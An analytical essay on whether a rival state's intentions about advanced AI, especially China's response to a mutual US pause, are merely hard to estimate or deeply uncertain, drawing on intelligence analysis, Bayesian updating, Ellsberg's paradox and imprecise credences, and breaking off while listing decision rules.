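# Whether a rival's AI intentions are deeply uncertain or merely hard to estimate

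## The dispute, and what it means for a state to intend something

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each government bases its AI policy partly on guesses about what the other will do. American officials do not know how Chinese leaders would respond if American companies slowed down, or whether those leaders have given it much thought, and Chinese officials have the same problem with Washington. Some analysts think a rival's intentions are merely hard to estimate, like next year's harvest, so a careful person can still give them a rough probability. Others think they are deeply uncertain, meaning that no single probability is better justified than many others.

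Much policy depends on the guess. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down AI development before somebody builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson notes that many people who make this argument begin by admitting that they aren't experts on China.

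Some officials state the third step as fact. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, as quoted in a Center for American Progress (2026) piece that urges Washington to test what talks with Beijing might yield. Others reject the step just as firmly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the claim that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS".

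This step in the chain is about a choice that people in another country have yet to make, whereas the other steps concern machines and competition. People who think such choices can be estimated will treat "China won't slow down" as a forecast with the probability left out. They think Chinese doctrine, spending and intelligence reporting are stable enough for an analyst to say whether "won't" means a 99% chance or a 70% one. Sceptics answer that no number can be justified. In their view, Chinese intentions about advanced AI are half-formed and disputed inside the system, and the outcome depends partly on what Washington does first. Economists call uncertainty that supports no number Knightian uncertainty, and some strategists who think they face it prefer decision rules that need no single probability. Both camps should object to the unqualified "won't", because it gives no probability and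 implies a certainty that sceptics doubt anyone could have.

Some people are similarly sceptical about foreign policy in general. In *War and Chance*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2019) uses the term "agnostics" for people who think that assessments of uncertainty in international politics are too unreliable to be useful. He replies that, taken to its conclusion, this view would make most policy debate pointless, because nobody could judge whether one policy was more likely to succeed than another. This is a strong reply to general scepticism, but a weaker one to somebody who accepts probabilities for elections and troop movements and doubts them only for what a rival would do about a technology that does not exist yet.

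Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so that a single system could do the job of a competent lawyer, accountant or programmer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such work, such as a system that could out-think the best physicists and the best generals. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Diplomats use these words loosely. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a US–Chinese dialogue on "superintelligence", with a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. According to a longer version on ChinaTechNews.com (2026), the Trump administration simply prefers that word for the technology. A promise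 about "superintelligence" could therefore cover a machine that nobody has built or products that companies already sell, and the question of whether a government intends to limit it is vague until somebody specifies which.

### Four things called an intention

"Intention" is no tidier. People use it for at least four things.

A *goal* is an outcome that a government wants. According to ChinaTechNews.com, President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the goal in this case. A *present plan* is what a government has now decided to do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that China's biggest AI policy of recent years is "AI+", a programme to use AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. A *conditional policy* is what a government would do in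 circumstances that have not arisen. One example is how Chinese leaders would respond if American companies stopped training larger models and Washington proposed a treaty with inspections. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. A government disposed to match restraint would probably match a cap on computing power this year and a quite different limit ten years from now, under other ministers.

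The word "intention" is clearest when it refers only to plans, whether present or conditional, and not to goals or dispositions. A government often has some of these four without the others. It can have the goal of leading the world in AI and still be disposed to stop if its rival stops. The same government may have no present plan to stop and no conditional plan for what to do if its rival stops, because nobody has required it to decide.

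Once these senses are separated, the "China won't slow down" argument looks weaker, or at least incomplete. Una Hajdari's *As the west mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had backed a call for Washington to help pace the AI race, and that Beijing had so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down. That is evidence about China's present plan, at a time when America was not slowing down either. But the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even the campaign group Pause AI, which the post places at the extreme end, asks primarily for an international pause under an enforceable treaty that China would also have to sign. The argument therefore needs a claim about China's conditional policy, namely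 that Chinese leaders would press on even if America offered to stop and each side could check on the other. If "China won't slow down" means only that China isn't slowing down now, it may well be true, but the argument's conclusion does not follow from it.

Game theory shows how wide the gap can be. One of the questions in Thompson's article is whether the American labs are in a prisoner's dilemma with China, and Sheehan answered that the dynamic is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. A China with those preferences would race whether America raced or paused. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders would rather see both countries pause than race ahead alone, perhaps because they too fear losing control of AI. They would still race while America raced, since falling behind would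 be the worst result for them, but they would stop if they were confident that America would stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

As long as America keeps going, these two Chinas build the same data centres and publish the same plans, so an observer who watches only what China does now can't tell them apart.

### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts have long distinguished between secrets and mysteries, and the distinction fits this problem well. Joseph Nye, who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, explained it to a commission on American intelligence in the *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). Secrets are things one can steal, like the size of a warhead on a Soviet missile. Mysteries are things it does no good to steal, "because the people you're stealing from don't know the answer, either". His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power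 in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

The most careful account of which intentions can be discovered is in the 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction by Lord Butler, a former British Cabinet Secretary. In a passage quoted by geopolitic.ro (2024), the review says that an enemy's intentions, like its order of battle, may be unknown but can in principle be discovered. It counts as mysteries what a leader truly believes and "what his reaction would be in certain circumstances", which can only be judged. In terms of the four senses, a present plan is a secret, because somebody in Beijing has the document, while a conditional policy is usually a mystery. David Omand, a former British intelligence co-ordinator, gives almost the same example of a mystery in *Reflections on Secret Intelligence* (2005): what dictators might do in circumstances yet to arise.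 He credits the distinction to the wartime scientist R. V. Jones.

Some conditional policies are secrets. General staffs write contingency plans, and a ministry somewhere may have a paper on how to respond to an American pause. Obtaining that paper would resolve less uncertainty than stealing a blueprint, because a leader who has approved the plan can still abandon it when the pause comes. Similarly, a leader who sincerely says "we would never stop" is predicting his own behavior and may be wrong.

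When leaders have not made up their minds, one view is that there is nothing to estimate, or at least nothing that is an intelligence officer's business. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, writes in *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) that intelligence exists to discover secrets, not to solve mysteries. His example of a mystery is who built Stonehenge, which has a fixed answer that nobody living knows, whereas Nye's question about Yeltsin's future had no answer yet. In the same article, Lowenthal takes for granted that analysts will face questions such as what North Korea's leader is likely to do next. He expects them to answer, and to be wrong more often than when they count missiles. Omand goes further and sees an advantage in giving mysteries to Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which has long experience and a structured process, though he worries that readers will think its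 speculative judgements rest on more intelligence than they do.

The better answer is that there is still a future event to forecast even when the decision has not been made. This holds for Nye's example. In January 1996, nobody could have stolen the answer about Yeltsin, but they could have studied his health, his rivals and the electoral calendar.

A coin that has not been tossed has no result to discover, but it still has a 50% chance of landing heads. When a rival has not yet made a decision, the analyst estimates what will feed into it: what the leaders want, how they have tended to behave, and who will take part. These are mostly the other senses of "intention".

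Sceptics can grant all of this and still object to the comparison with a coin. People have tossed coins millions of times, but no government has ever had to decide whether to halt a superintelligence programme because its rival had halted one. The analyst has no run of similar cases to count, so the probability may reflect little beyond the analyst's own assumptions. Still, a question can be a mystery and take a probability. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, writes in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that nobody can answer a mystery, only frame it, by finding the critical factors and asking how they might interact. He also notes that some threats depend on their target, as when terrorists shape their plans to the gaps in a country's defences. But he compares framing a mystery to the work of doctors, who start from a rough probability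 of disease and revise it as test results come in. The distinction is more useful for deciding where to look for evidence. A spy may find a present plan, but Nye told the commission that much of the good analysis of mysteries draws on diverse open sources.

### Whose intention?

Talking about what "China" would do treats a country as if it had one mind, which can mislead. *Deciphering China's Intentions*, published by The Asan Forum and written by an analyst at the US National Defense University, gives the example of Chinese leaders' goal of "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. The phrase might mean modern equipment, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or the ability to operate around the world, and outsiders can't tell whether senior party officials themselves know which. The analyst thinks it more likely that each bureaucracy turns the general guidance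 into plans that suit its own constraints. More precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan probably do not exist yet.

Organisations also have purposes of their own. According to the same article, the Chinese navy stresses long-range missions, which require expensive ships such as aircraft carriers, partly because it competes with the other services for money. The air force has built long-range bombers, and the army insists on its central part in any Taiwan campaign. Chinese firms have used the Belt and Road Initiative, the state's overseas infrastructure programme, to pursue profits instead of the party's agenda. An observer who infers a single strategy from the carriers and the construction contracts will attribute to the leadership choices that it did not make, or made for other reasons.

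AI adds powerful companies to the actors involved. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 showing that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. An outsider can learn only a little from that company's goal about what the Politburo wants. America is also divided. In the summer when AI company employees asked Washington to help pace the race, the Treasury Secretary was about to tell an audience that a pause was impossible. A Chinese analyst who asked what "America" intended would have had to specify whose intention counted.

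States do have some intentions. The Asan Forum analyst thinks that some dangerous encounters between Chinese and foreign ships or aircraft may come from poor training or reckless crews, but that China's building of artificial islands in the South China Sea looks like a careful plan, carried out in stages. In a usable sense, a state intends something when its decision-making procedures reliably produce one course of action and its agencies then follow it. For a conditional policy, the question is what those procedures would produce if the circumstances arose. An estimator can try to forecast that without assuming that anyone already knows the answer. The sceptic worries that the result may depend on which ministry wrote the first memo, or on who happened to be leader that year.

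### Probability, Bayes's rule and expected value

The probabilities in this dispute are degrees of belief. Someone who says there is a 20% chance that China would keep a mutual pause is saying how strongly they believe it, given what they know. Two people can reasonably give different figures for the same claim. Friedman recounts that when President Obama asked in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, his advisers' answers ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Bin Laden either was there or he wasn't, so this was a secret in the strict sense, and the percentages described how confident the advisers were. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused.

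Verbal estimates can be more misleading than numerical ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". President Kennedy came to believe they had endorsed the plan, but the officer who wrote the report later said the chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten.

Friedman also separates probability from confidence, meaning how sound a basis one has for the probability. Somebody might give a 50% chance of heads in a coin toss and a 50% chance of a candidate winning an election they have not followed, and hold the first figure with high confidence and the second with almost none. Much of what sceptics say about Chinese intentions could be read as a complaint about low confidence. The stronger sceptics claim that nobody should assign a probability to those intentions at all.

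A *prior* is the probability that one gives a claim before counting a new piece of evidence, like the 20% above. Bayes's rule says how to revise it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for the claim against four chances against it. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Chinese leaders would be twice as likely to agree to the alert channel for AI incidents if they were the sort who would keep a mutual pause. This invented figure gives a likelihood ratio of 2. An analyst who began at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, would end at 2 to 4, or about 33%. A more hopeful analyst who began at 3 to 2, or 60%, would end at 3 to 1, or 75%. Both would double their odds in response to the same event, but they would still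 disagree because they started from different odds.

Evidence doesn't help us choose between two explanations if it is equally likely under both. A China that would never stop racing and a China that would stop if America did would both race while America races, so the fact that China is racing now has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the odds roughly unchanged. Omand illustrates this with a parable adapted from Bertrand Russell. The chickens on a farm intercept a message showing that the farmer is ordering much more chicken feed. He may have finally decided to treat them well, or he may be fattening them for slaughter. The order fits either explanation, so the chickens' conclusion depends on what they already believed about farmers. Omand also warns intelligence officers that anyone who looks only for reports confirming a judgement will probably find some, and will become more confident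 in the judgement than the evidence justifies.

*Expected value* connects beliefs to choices. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that offering China a mutual pause would be worth 3 units to America if China kept it and would cost 1 unit if China cheated, while making no offer is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that China keeps the pause, the offer is worth

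3*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

which is above zero whenever *p* is more than one in four. At 20% the offer has an expected value of −0.2 and America should not make it. At one in three, after the news of the alert channel, the value is about +0.33 and America should. The units are made up, and with a far larger loss from cheating the threshold would climb, which is why people who fear a decisive Chinese lead can look at the same probability and refuse.

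Friedman argues that nobody can support a foreign policy without believing it is likely enough to succeed that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. By that standard, anyone who says that America can't slow down because China won't has already placed *p* below some threshold, even if they would never agree to write the number down.

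## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long argued about whether anyone is entitled to such a number. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculating or by counting. With uncertainty they don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

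An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives examples. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six. An insurer can learn by counting what share of buildings will burn, and a champagne maker can learn the same way what share of bottles will burst and treat the loss as a fixed cost. Neither method helps a manufacturer decide whether to build a bigger factory, because too few other decisions are similar enough. Knight noticed that the manufacturer will still put a probability on success and judge how good that estimate is. He thought the result had the form of a probability but no objective basis.

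A rival's response to an American pause looks a lot like the factory decision, but Knight hedged his distinction. He thought nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class of similar cases if they accept a loose enough idea of similarity. They can also group cases by who is judging and ask how often that person has been right about all sorts of questions, which is roughly how people now score forecasters. Knight even conceded that when someone faces a single case, taken by itself, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, since they will settle on a fraction and act on it either way. He thought an intelligent person might treat a case as truly isolated only if their whole fortune or their life was at stake. Trusting a rival not to build superintelligence comes close to that, so a strategist who refuses to use a probability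 for it can't claim Knight's full support.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes held a similar view in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. His examples of uncertainty included the price of copper twenty years ahead and the prospect of a European war, which depended on the intentions of states. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things: "We simply do not know." Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. They do this partly by copying what everybody else thinks, and he warned that opinions with so flimsy a basis can change suddenly and violently. The view that China won't slow down, which many non-experts repeat, could be one of them.

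Keynes allowed for judgments between a numerical probability and no estimate at all. The political scientists Katzenstein and Seybert recount in *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory* that he thought people could often say only that one conclusion was more probable than another, less probable or equally probable. An analyst might say that Beijing is more likely to keep a pause with inspections than one without, and decline to put a figure on either.

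### What a bet reveals

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) had already given a reply in *Truth and probability*, which is to offer the doubter a bet. If an official says that nobody could put a number on whether Beijing would keep a mutual pause for a year, we can offer her a choice between $100 if Beijing keeps it and $100 if a card from a shuffled pack is a heart. If she takes the card, she is treating Beijing's restraint as less than 25% likely. If she would rather bet on Beijing than on drawing the ace of spades, she is treating it as more than about 2% likely. Enough of these choices will narrow her probability to a small range, even if she still says that nobody could put a number on it.

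Ramsey also argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because otherwise somebody can make a "book" against the person who holds them, a set of bets that loses that person money whatever happens. Suppose the official puts a 60% probability on Beijing keeping the pause and 60% on it not doing so, which adds up to more than 100%. She would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if Beijing keeps the pause and $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it doesn't, so she would spend $12 and collect $10 either way.

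The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same theory. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it the form that economists still use. Savage laid down rules for consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected value, with outcomes measured by how much they care about them. If Savage is right, Knight's distinction is unnecessary, because a probability only summarises a person's preferences among bets, and people have preferences about wars and pauses as well as about dice.

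This shows that a person's choices can reveal a probability, but not that the probability is justified. Two officials could assign 2% and 98% to the same event and both be perfectly consistent. Ramsey called consistency a "lesser logic". Knightian uncertainty is a claim about justification, so a sceptic can take the bet, reveal a probability of 30%, and still say that 10% or 60% would have been equally justified.

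The argument also assumes that the official will name one price and take either side of the bet at that price, which real bookmakers don't do. If she would buy the $10 ticket for no more than $2 and sell it for no less than $6, nobody can make a book against her, and her behaviour reveals only a range of probabilities, from 20% to 60%.

### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's rules also forbid choices that many thoughtful people want to make. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can choose among bets that pay $100 or nothing, depending on the color of the one ball you draw.

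| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | 0 | 0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B: black | 0 | $100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D: black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. Each choice seems sensible, but no single probability of drawing black can explain both. Someone who prefers A to B must think black is less probable than red, which has a probability of 1/3. Someone who prefers D to C must think black-or-yellow is more probable than red-or-yellow. Since yellow wins in both of those bets, they must think black is more probable than red. A dislike of taking risks can't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

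Savage's followers would argue that yellow should make no difference to either choice, because A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D. Without the yellow column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

As the last column shows, people seem to pick the bets whose chances they know and avoid the ones whose chances might be much better or much worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

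The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue that the usual preferences are inconsistent. Suppose you toss a fair coin and take bet A on heads and bet D on tails. Whatever colour you draw, you have a 50% chance of winning. The same is true if you take B on heads and C on tails, so the two plans offer the same chance of winning. Yet somebody with the usual preferences thinks the first plan gives them the better bet whichever way the coin lands.

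Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, reported that ambiguity aversion appears when people compare a clear bet with a vague one and seems to disappear when they judge only one bet. The facts about the vague bet are the same either way, which suggests that people are reacting to the contrast and not to the evidence. Or they may notice how little evidence they have only when they see better evidence next to it.

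Ellsberg thought that people who choose this way are being reasonable. They choose deliberately, a simple rule describes their choices, and they do not want to follow Savage's rules. Those rules are meant as advice about how to choose. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, argues that the urn example therefore cast doubt on the normative value of Savage's theory, which is worse for the theory than finding that people are often inconsistent.

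Raiffa's coin works in the urn example because any fall in the chance of drawing black comes with an equal rise in the chance of drawing yellow, so the bettor can offset a bet on one with a bet on the other. A government considering offering China a pause has no such offsetting bet, so the practical remedy is mostly unavailable to it, even though the charge of inconsistency still applies.

### Sharp and imprecise credences

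Philosophers have a parallel dispute about *credences*, or degrees of belief. Some think a rational person's credences are always *sharp*, meaning single numbers, and others think they may be *imprecise*, meaning ranges or sets of numbers.

James Joyce defended the imprecise view in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), mainly on the idea that a belief shouldn't be more definite than the evidence for it. Someone who knows nothing about Chinese politics might give a 50% chance that Beijing would keep a pause, because it either would or wouldn't. But if they listed three possibilities (keeping the pause, cheating in secret and walking out openly) and treated them as equally likely, they would give 33%. Their estimate depends on how they list the possibilities, even though they have learned nothing new about China.

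Adam Elga's reply, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), uses two bets offered one straight after the other. Applied to a pause, the first bet loses $10 if Beijing would keep it and wins $15 if it wouldn't. The second wins $15 if Beijing would keep it and loses $10 if it wouldn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If someone has a sharp probability *p* that Beijing would keep the pause, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 60%, and the second is worth 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. So a person with any sharp credence will want at least one of them. For someone whose credence ranges from 20% to 60%, the second bet has an expected loss at 20% and the first is worth nothing at 60%, so they may see no compelling reason to take either, and can turn down a certain $5 without breaking any rule.

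The obvious fix is to require anyone who refused the first bet to take the second. Elga objects that the first bet is over by then, so it would be strange if it determined whether the second is worth taking. This is a real problem for using imprecise credences to guide action. It is less useful for estimating Chinese intentions, because someone who accepts Elga's argument still has to pick a number between 20% and 60%, and the argument doesn't help them pick it.

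Defenders of sharp credences can also explain why some 50% estimates feel flimsier than others. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another might have any bias, with every bias equally likely. Each has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. If both land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to two in three for the other. On this account, an estimate based on thin evidence is one that new evidence changes easily, so no range is needed. Defenders of imprecision will ask why every bias should be equally likely, which raises the problem of drawing up the list again.

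Weak evidence mostly shifts a range of probabilities, while strong evidence can narrow it almost to a single number. Someone who starts at 20% to 60% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 ends up at about 33% to 75%, which is no narrower. A likelihood ratio of 100 would narrow the range to between about 96% and 99%. But someone who starts with a range from 0% to 100% can never learn anything, because no likelihood ratio can change a probability of 0% or 100%. A sceptic about Chinese intentions therefore has good reason to admit that at least some probabilities are too extreme.

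### Deep uncertainty and four conditions behind it

Long-term planners use a broader term, *deep uncertainty*. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that relates the main forces at work, the probabilities to put into that model, and how to value the outcomes. They write about decisions with consequences decades away, such as how to make economic growth sustainable, and recommend strategies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

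This definition is broad enough that disagreement alone meets it, even if everyone involved has a sharp probability. President Obama's advisers could not agree on the probability that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, so under this definition they faced deep uncertainty about a settled fact that was merely hidden from them. Two officials could also agree on every probability and still meet the definition because one thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a nuisance and the other thinks it would be a catastrophe. Calling a question "deeply uncertain" therefore doesn't imply that no probability is justified. People use the phrase for four different conditions, which should be considered separately.

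Suppose an offer of a mutual pause is worth 4*p* − 1, where *p* is again the probability that Beijing would keep it. An analyst might have *one very spread-out distribution* for *p*, in which every value from 20% to 60% is equally likely. Although she would like better evidence, she can make a single decision using the average, 40%, which makes the offer worth 0.6.

Another analyst has *a set of distributions*. He also considers every probability from 20% to 60% possible, but he has no grounds for giving one more weight than another, so he can't average them. The offer's expected value could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.4, so he can't say whether it is a good idea. This is the imprecise credence that Joyce defends and the usual modern reading of Knightian uncertainty.

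The two analysts are easy to confuse, because both will say "somewhere between 20 and 60%" if somebody asks them.

An analyst may also have *an incomplete list of possibilities*. Knight allowed for this when he mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. The analyst can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of 10%, leaving 40% for keeping the pause and 50% for cheating. If keeping the pause is worth 3 and cheating is worth −1, the offer is worth 0.7 plus a tenth of the value of "something else". Nobody can supply that value, and if it is below −7 the offer is a bad one. Bayes's rule is also hard to apply, because it requires the probability of the evidence if "something else" were true. Lempert and colleagues suggest using computers to generate up to millions of scenarios, in the hope that one will be close enough to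 what happens. That helps, but a computer can only combine elements that somebody thought to include.

Finally, some *probabilities depend on one's own act*. Suppose the probability *p* that Beijing would keep a pause is 60% if America's offer includes inspections and 20% if it doesn't. Both figures are precise and may be very well founded, but *p* has no single value until Washington decides what to offer. An analyst who averages the two to get 40% describes neither case.

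A rival's intentions are merely hard to estimate only when the analyst has a single spread-out distribution and lacks nothing but evidence. An analyst with a set of distributions also lacks a way to weigh the evidence, and one with an incomplete list has not identified all the possibilities. Act-dependence may involve no ignorance about the rival at all. The conditions can also combine. For example, an analyst may have one range of probabilities for an offer with inspections and another for an offer without them.

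### What scholars of international relations mean by uncertainty

Scholars of international relations use "uncertainty" in several of these senses, usually without saying which one they mean. Brian Rathbun's *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (2007) identifies four meanings, each associated with a different school. Realists, who stress that no authority stands above states, mean *fear*, since a state can never rule out an attack. Rationalists, who study states as bargainers, mean *ignorance* of things that the other side knows about itself. Cognitivists, who study how leaders think, mean *confusion* in a world too complicated for anyone to take in. Constructivists, who study how norms and identities form, mean *indeterminacy*, because events have no fixed meaning until people give them one.

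Ignorance corresponds to the single spread-out distribution. A rationalist lists the kinds of government Beijing might be, gives each a prior and updates as signals come in. Confusion tends to produce sets of distributions, because an analyst who can't tell which model of Chinese politics is right will get a different probability from each. It also produces incomplete lists, because the shortcuts people use in complicated situations leave out some possibilities. Indeterminacy corresponds to incomplete lists and act-dependence. If Chinese views on a pause will form partly through talks with Americans, some possible outcomes aren't options yet, and which ones become options depends on what the Americans do.

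Fear doesn't match any of the four conditions. A state can assign a precise 2% probability to a ruinous attack and still arm itself against one. When a realist says that China's intentions are too uncertain to trust, they may mean that the probability of an attack is unknown or that 2% is too high.

Katzenstein and Seybert think most of the field treats uncertainty as risk. They distinguish known unknowns, which better information may turn into calculable risk, from unknown unknowns, which no information can make calculable. They trace the habit in security studies to Thomas Schelling, whose theory of nuclear deterrence relied on "the threat that leaves something to chance" and, in their reading, treated accidents as draws from a known distribution. They cite a count that found the word "risk" 102 times in Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* and "uncertain" or "uncertainty" ten times.

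Katzenstein and Seybert make a similar complaint about James Fearon, who helped found the bargaining theory of war. Fearon wrote that truly rational agents with the same information should assign the same probability to an uncertain outcome. They reply that the two sides in a crisis often have different models of how the world works. There are also too few wars and crises for experience to eliminate the bad models.

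Katzenstein and Seybert's most striking example is a near-automatic nuclear strike force that the Soviet Union deployed in secret in the mid-1980s. Many American officials and analysts then believed that the two sides had reached an understanding about how arms control kept the peace. Katzenstein and Seybert insist that the force reveals a different worldview and was not just missing information. It was surely missing information too, since a well-placed spy could have reported it. But an analyst who had never thought of such a force could not have given it a probability, and would have had little reason to send a spy to look for it.

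Part of the critics' charge goes too far. Bayes's rule lets people with different priors disagree, so a scholar can drop Fearon's assumption and still use probabilities. Clashing worldviews amount to a set of distributions, which strong enough evidence can narrow. The critics' argument about incomplete lists of possibilities is stronger. When some readers suggested that scholars could express their doubts by putting confidence intervals around their estimates, the critics replied that it is hard to see how anybody could specify an interval for unknown unknowns. But their known unknowns include both spread-out distributions and sets of distributions, so the distinction between known and unknown unknowns doesn't separate analysts who can take an average from those who can't.

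Governments talk about uncertainty more than scholars do, but they may not take it any more seriously. *Taking uncertainty seriously (2016)* argues that the planners of Britain's 2010 defence review rightly invoked uncertainty but implied great confidence in Western power and foresight.

### Four questions to ask about Beijing and Washington

Four questions help test these distinctions. Will Beijing finish a very large state-run AI computing cluster, say one that draws two gigawatts, by the end of 2028? Do its top leaders expect AGI within five years? Would it keep to an agreed pause if it suspected the other side of cheating? What would it do with a decisive lead in AI? A Chinese analyst could ask the same questions about Washington.

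| Question | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| A very large state-run cluster by a set date | One spread-out distribution | One spread-out distribution |
| Leaders' expectations of AGI | A set of distributions that good intelligence could narrow | A narrower set, but the leaders may soon change |
| Keeping a pause despite suspicions | A set of distributions that also depends on American acts | A set of distributions that also depends on Chinese acts |
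| Use of a decisive lead | An incomplete list, with the other difficulties on top | The same, with one loose precedent |

The cluster is close to Knight's insurance cases. Governments have built many large things, so an analyst can count how often they finish on time, adjust for the supply of chips and electricity, and monitor the site by satellite. American export controls could change the answer, which introduces some act-dependence, but the analyst can make a separate forecast for each likely policy. An American government cluster is easier to forecast because most of the money would have to pass through a public budget. But this may be the wrong forecast, because private companies build America's largest clusters, and Beijing would need to work out what Washington could do with machines the government doesn't own.

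The question of what leaders expect is about the present, so in one sense it already has an answer. Lord Butler's review still counted a leader's true beliefs among the mysteries, with good reason. A leader who expects AGI in three years and one who wants better factory robots are about equally likely to give a speech on the importance of AI, so the speech has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish them. A leader may also never have thought about AGI, or may mean something different by it, and an analyst has to include those possibilities alongside "yes" and "no" before assigning any probabilities. American leaders talk more openly, which gives Beijing more evidence, but they also talk to win votes and budgets, and an election can replace them all well within the five years.

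The question about cheating concerns a conditional policy. There are similar cases only if one loosens the standard for similarity or, as Knight put it, lets the bars down. An analyst who looks at how states behaved when they suspected cheating on arms control treaties may get a different probability from one who looks at trade agreements, and it isn't obvious which class a pause on AI belongs to. The answer also depends on how the accused side behaves. Beijing might stay in the agreement only if Washington let inspectors into the suspect data centre. Washington's decision would likewise depend on Beijing's behaviour, and also on whether the president, Congress or the companies had the final say.

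Nobody can list all the options a government would have with a decisive lead. A government with superintelligence might use it to disarm its rivals, to sell them medicines, or to do something that only a superintelligence would think of. Its leaders would face a situation that is new to them and that they probably haven't planned for, and their choice would also depend on how their rival had behaved up to then. The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An American might take that as evidence that the United States tends to show restraint, while a Chinese analyst might give more weight to the two bombs it had already dropped on Japan.

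## Whether the kind of uncertainty settles the choice of decision rule

Telling a government to use a robust rule, which doesn't rely on a single probability, doesn't yet settle what it should do, because two of the best-known robust rules can lead to opposite choices in the same decision. People who think a rival's intentions are deeply uncertain often recommend a robust rule for that reason. If the intentions were merely hard to estimate, they argue, a government could use Bayesian analysis, updating its probabilities on evidence and choosing the act with the best expected value.

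Suppose America must choose between racing to build advanced AI and holding back, and China will do one or the other whatever America chooses. (Real rivals respond to each other, but the example is simpler if they don't.) These invented numbers show how much America values each outcome:

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 | 5 |
| Restraint | 0 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, racing has an expected value of 4(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 4 + *p*, and restraint has an expected value of 10*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is more than 4/9, or about 44%. An analyst who puts *p* at 50% will recommend restraint (5 to 4.5), and one who puts it at 40% will recommend racing (4.4 to 4).

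Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out this rule next to the two robust rules that people discuss most. Let *w*(*a*, *s*) be the value of act *a* in state *s*, where a state is one of the ways the world might be. Then:

- *Expected value*: choose the act with the highest sum, over all states, of *p*(*s*) × *w*(*a*, *s*).
- *Maximin*: choose the act with the highest min *w*(*a*, *s*), its value in the state that is worst for it.
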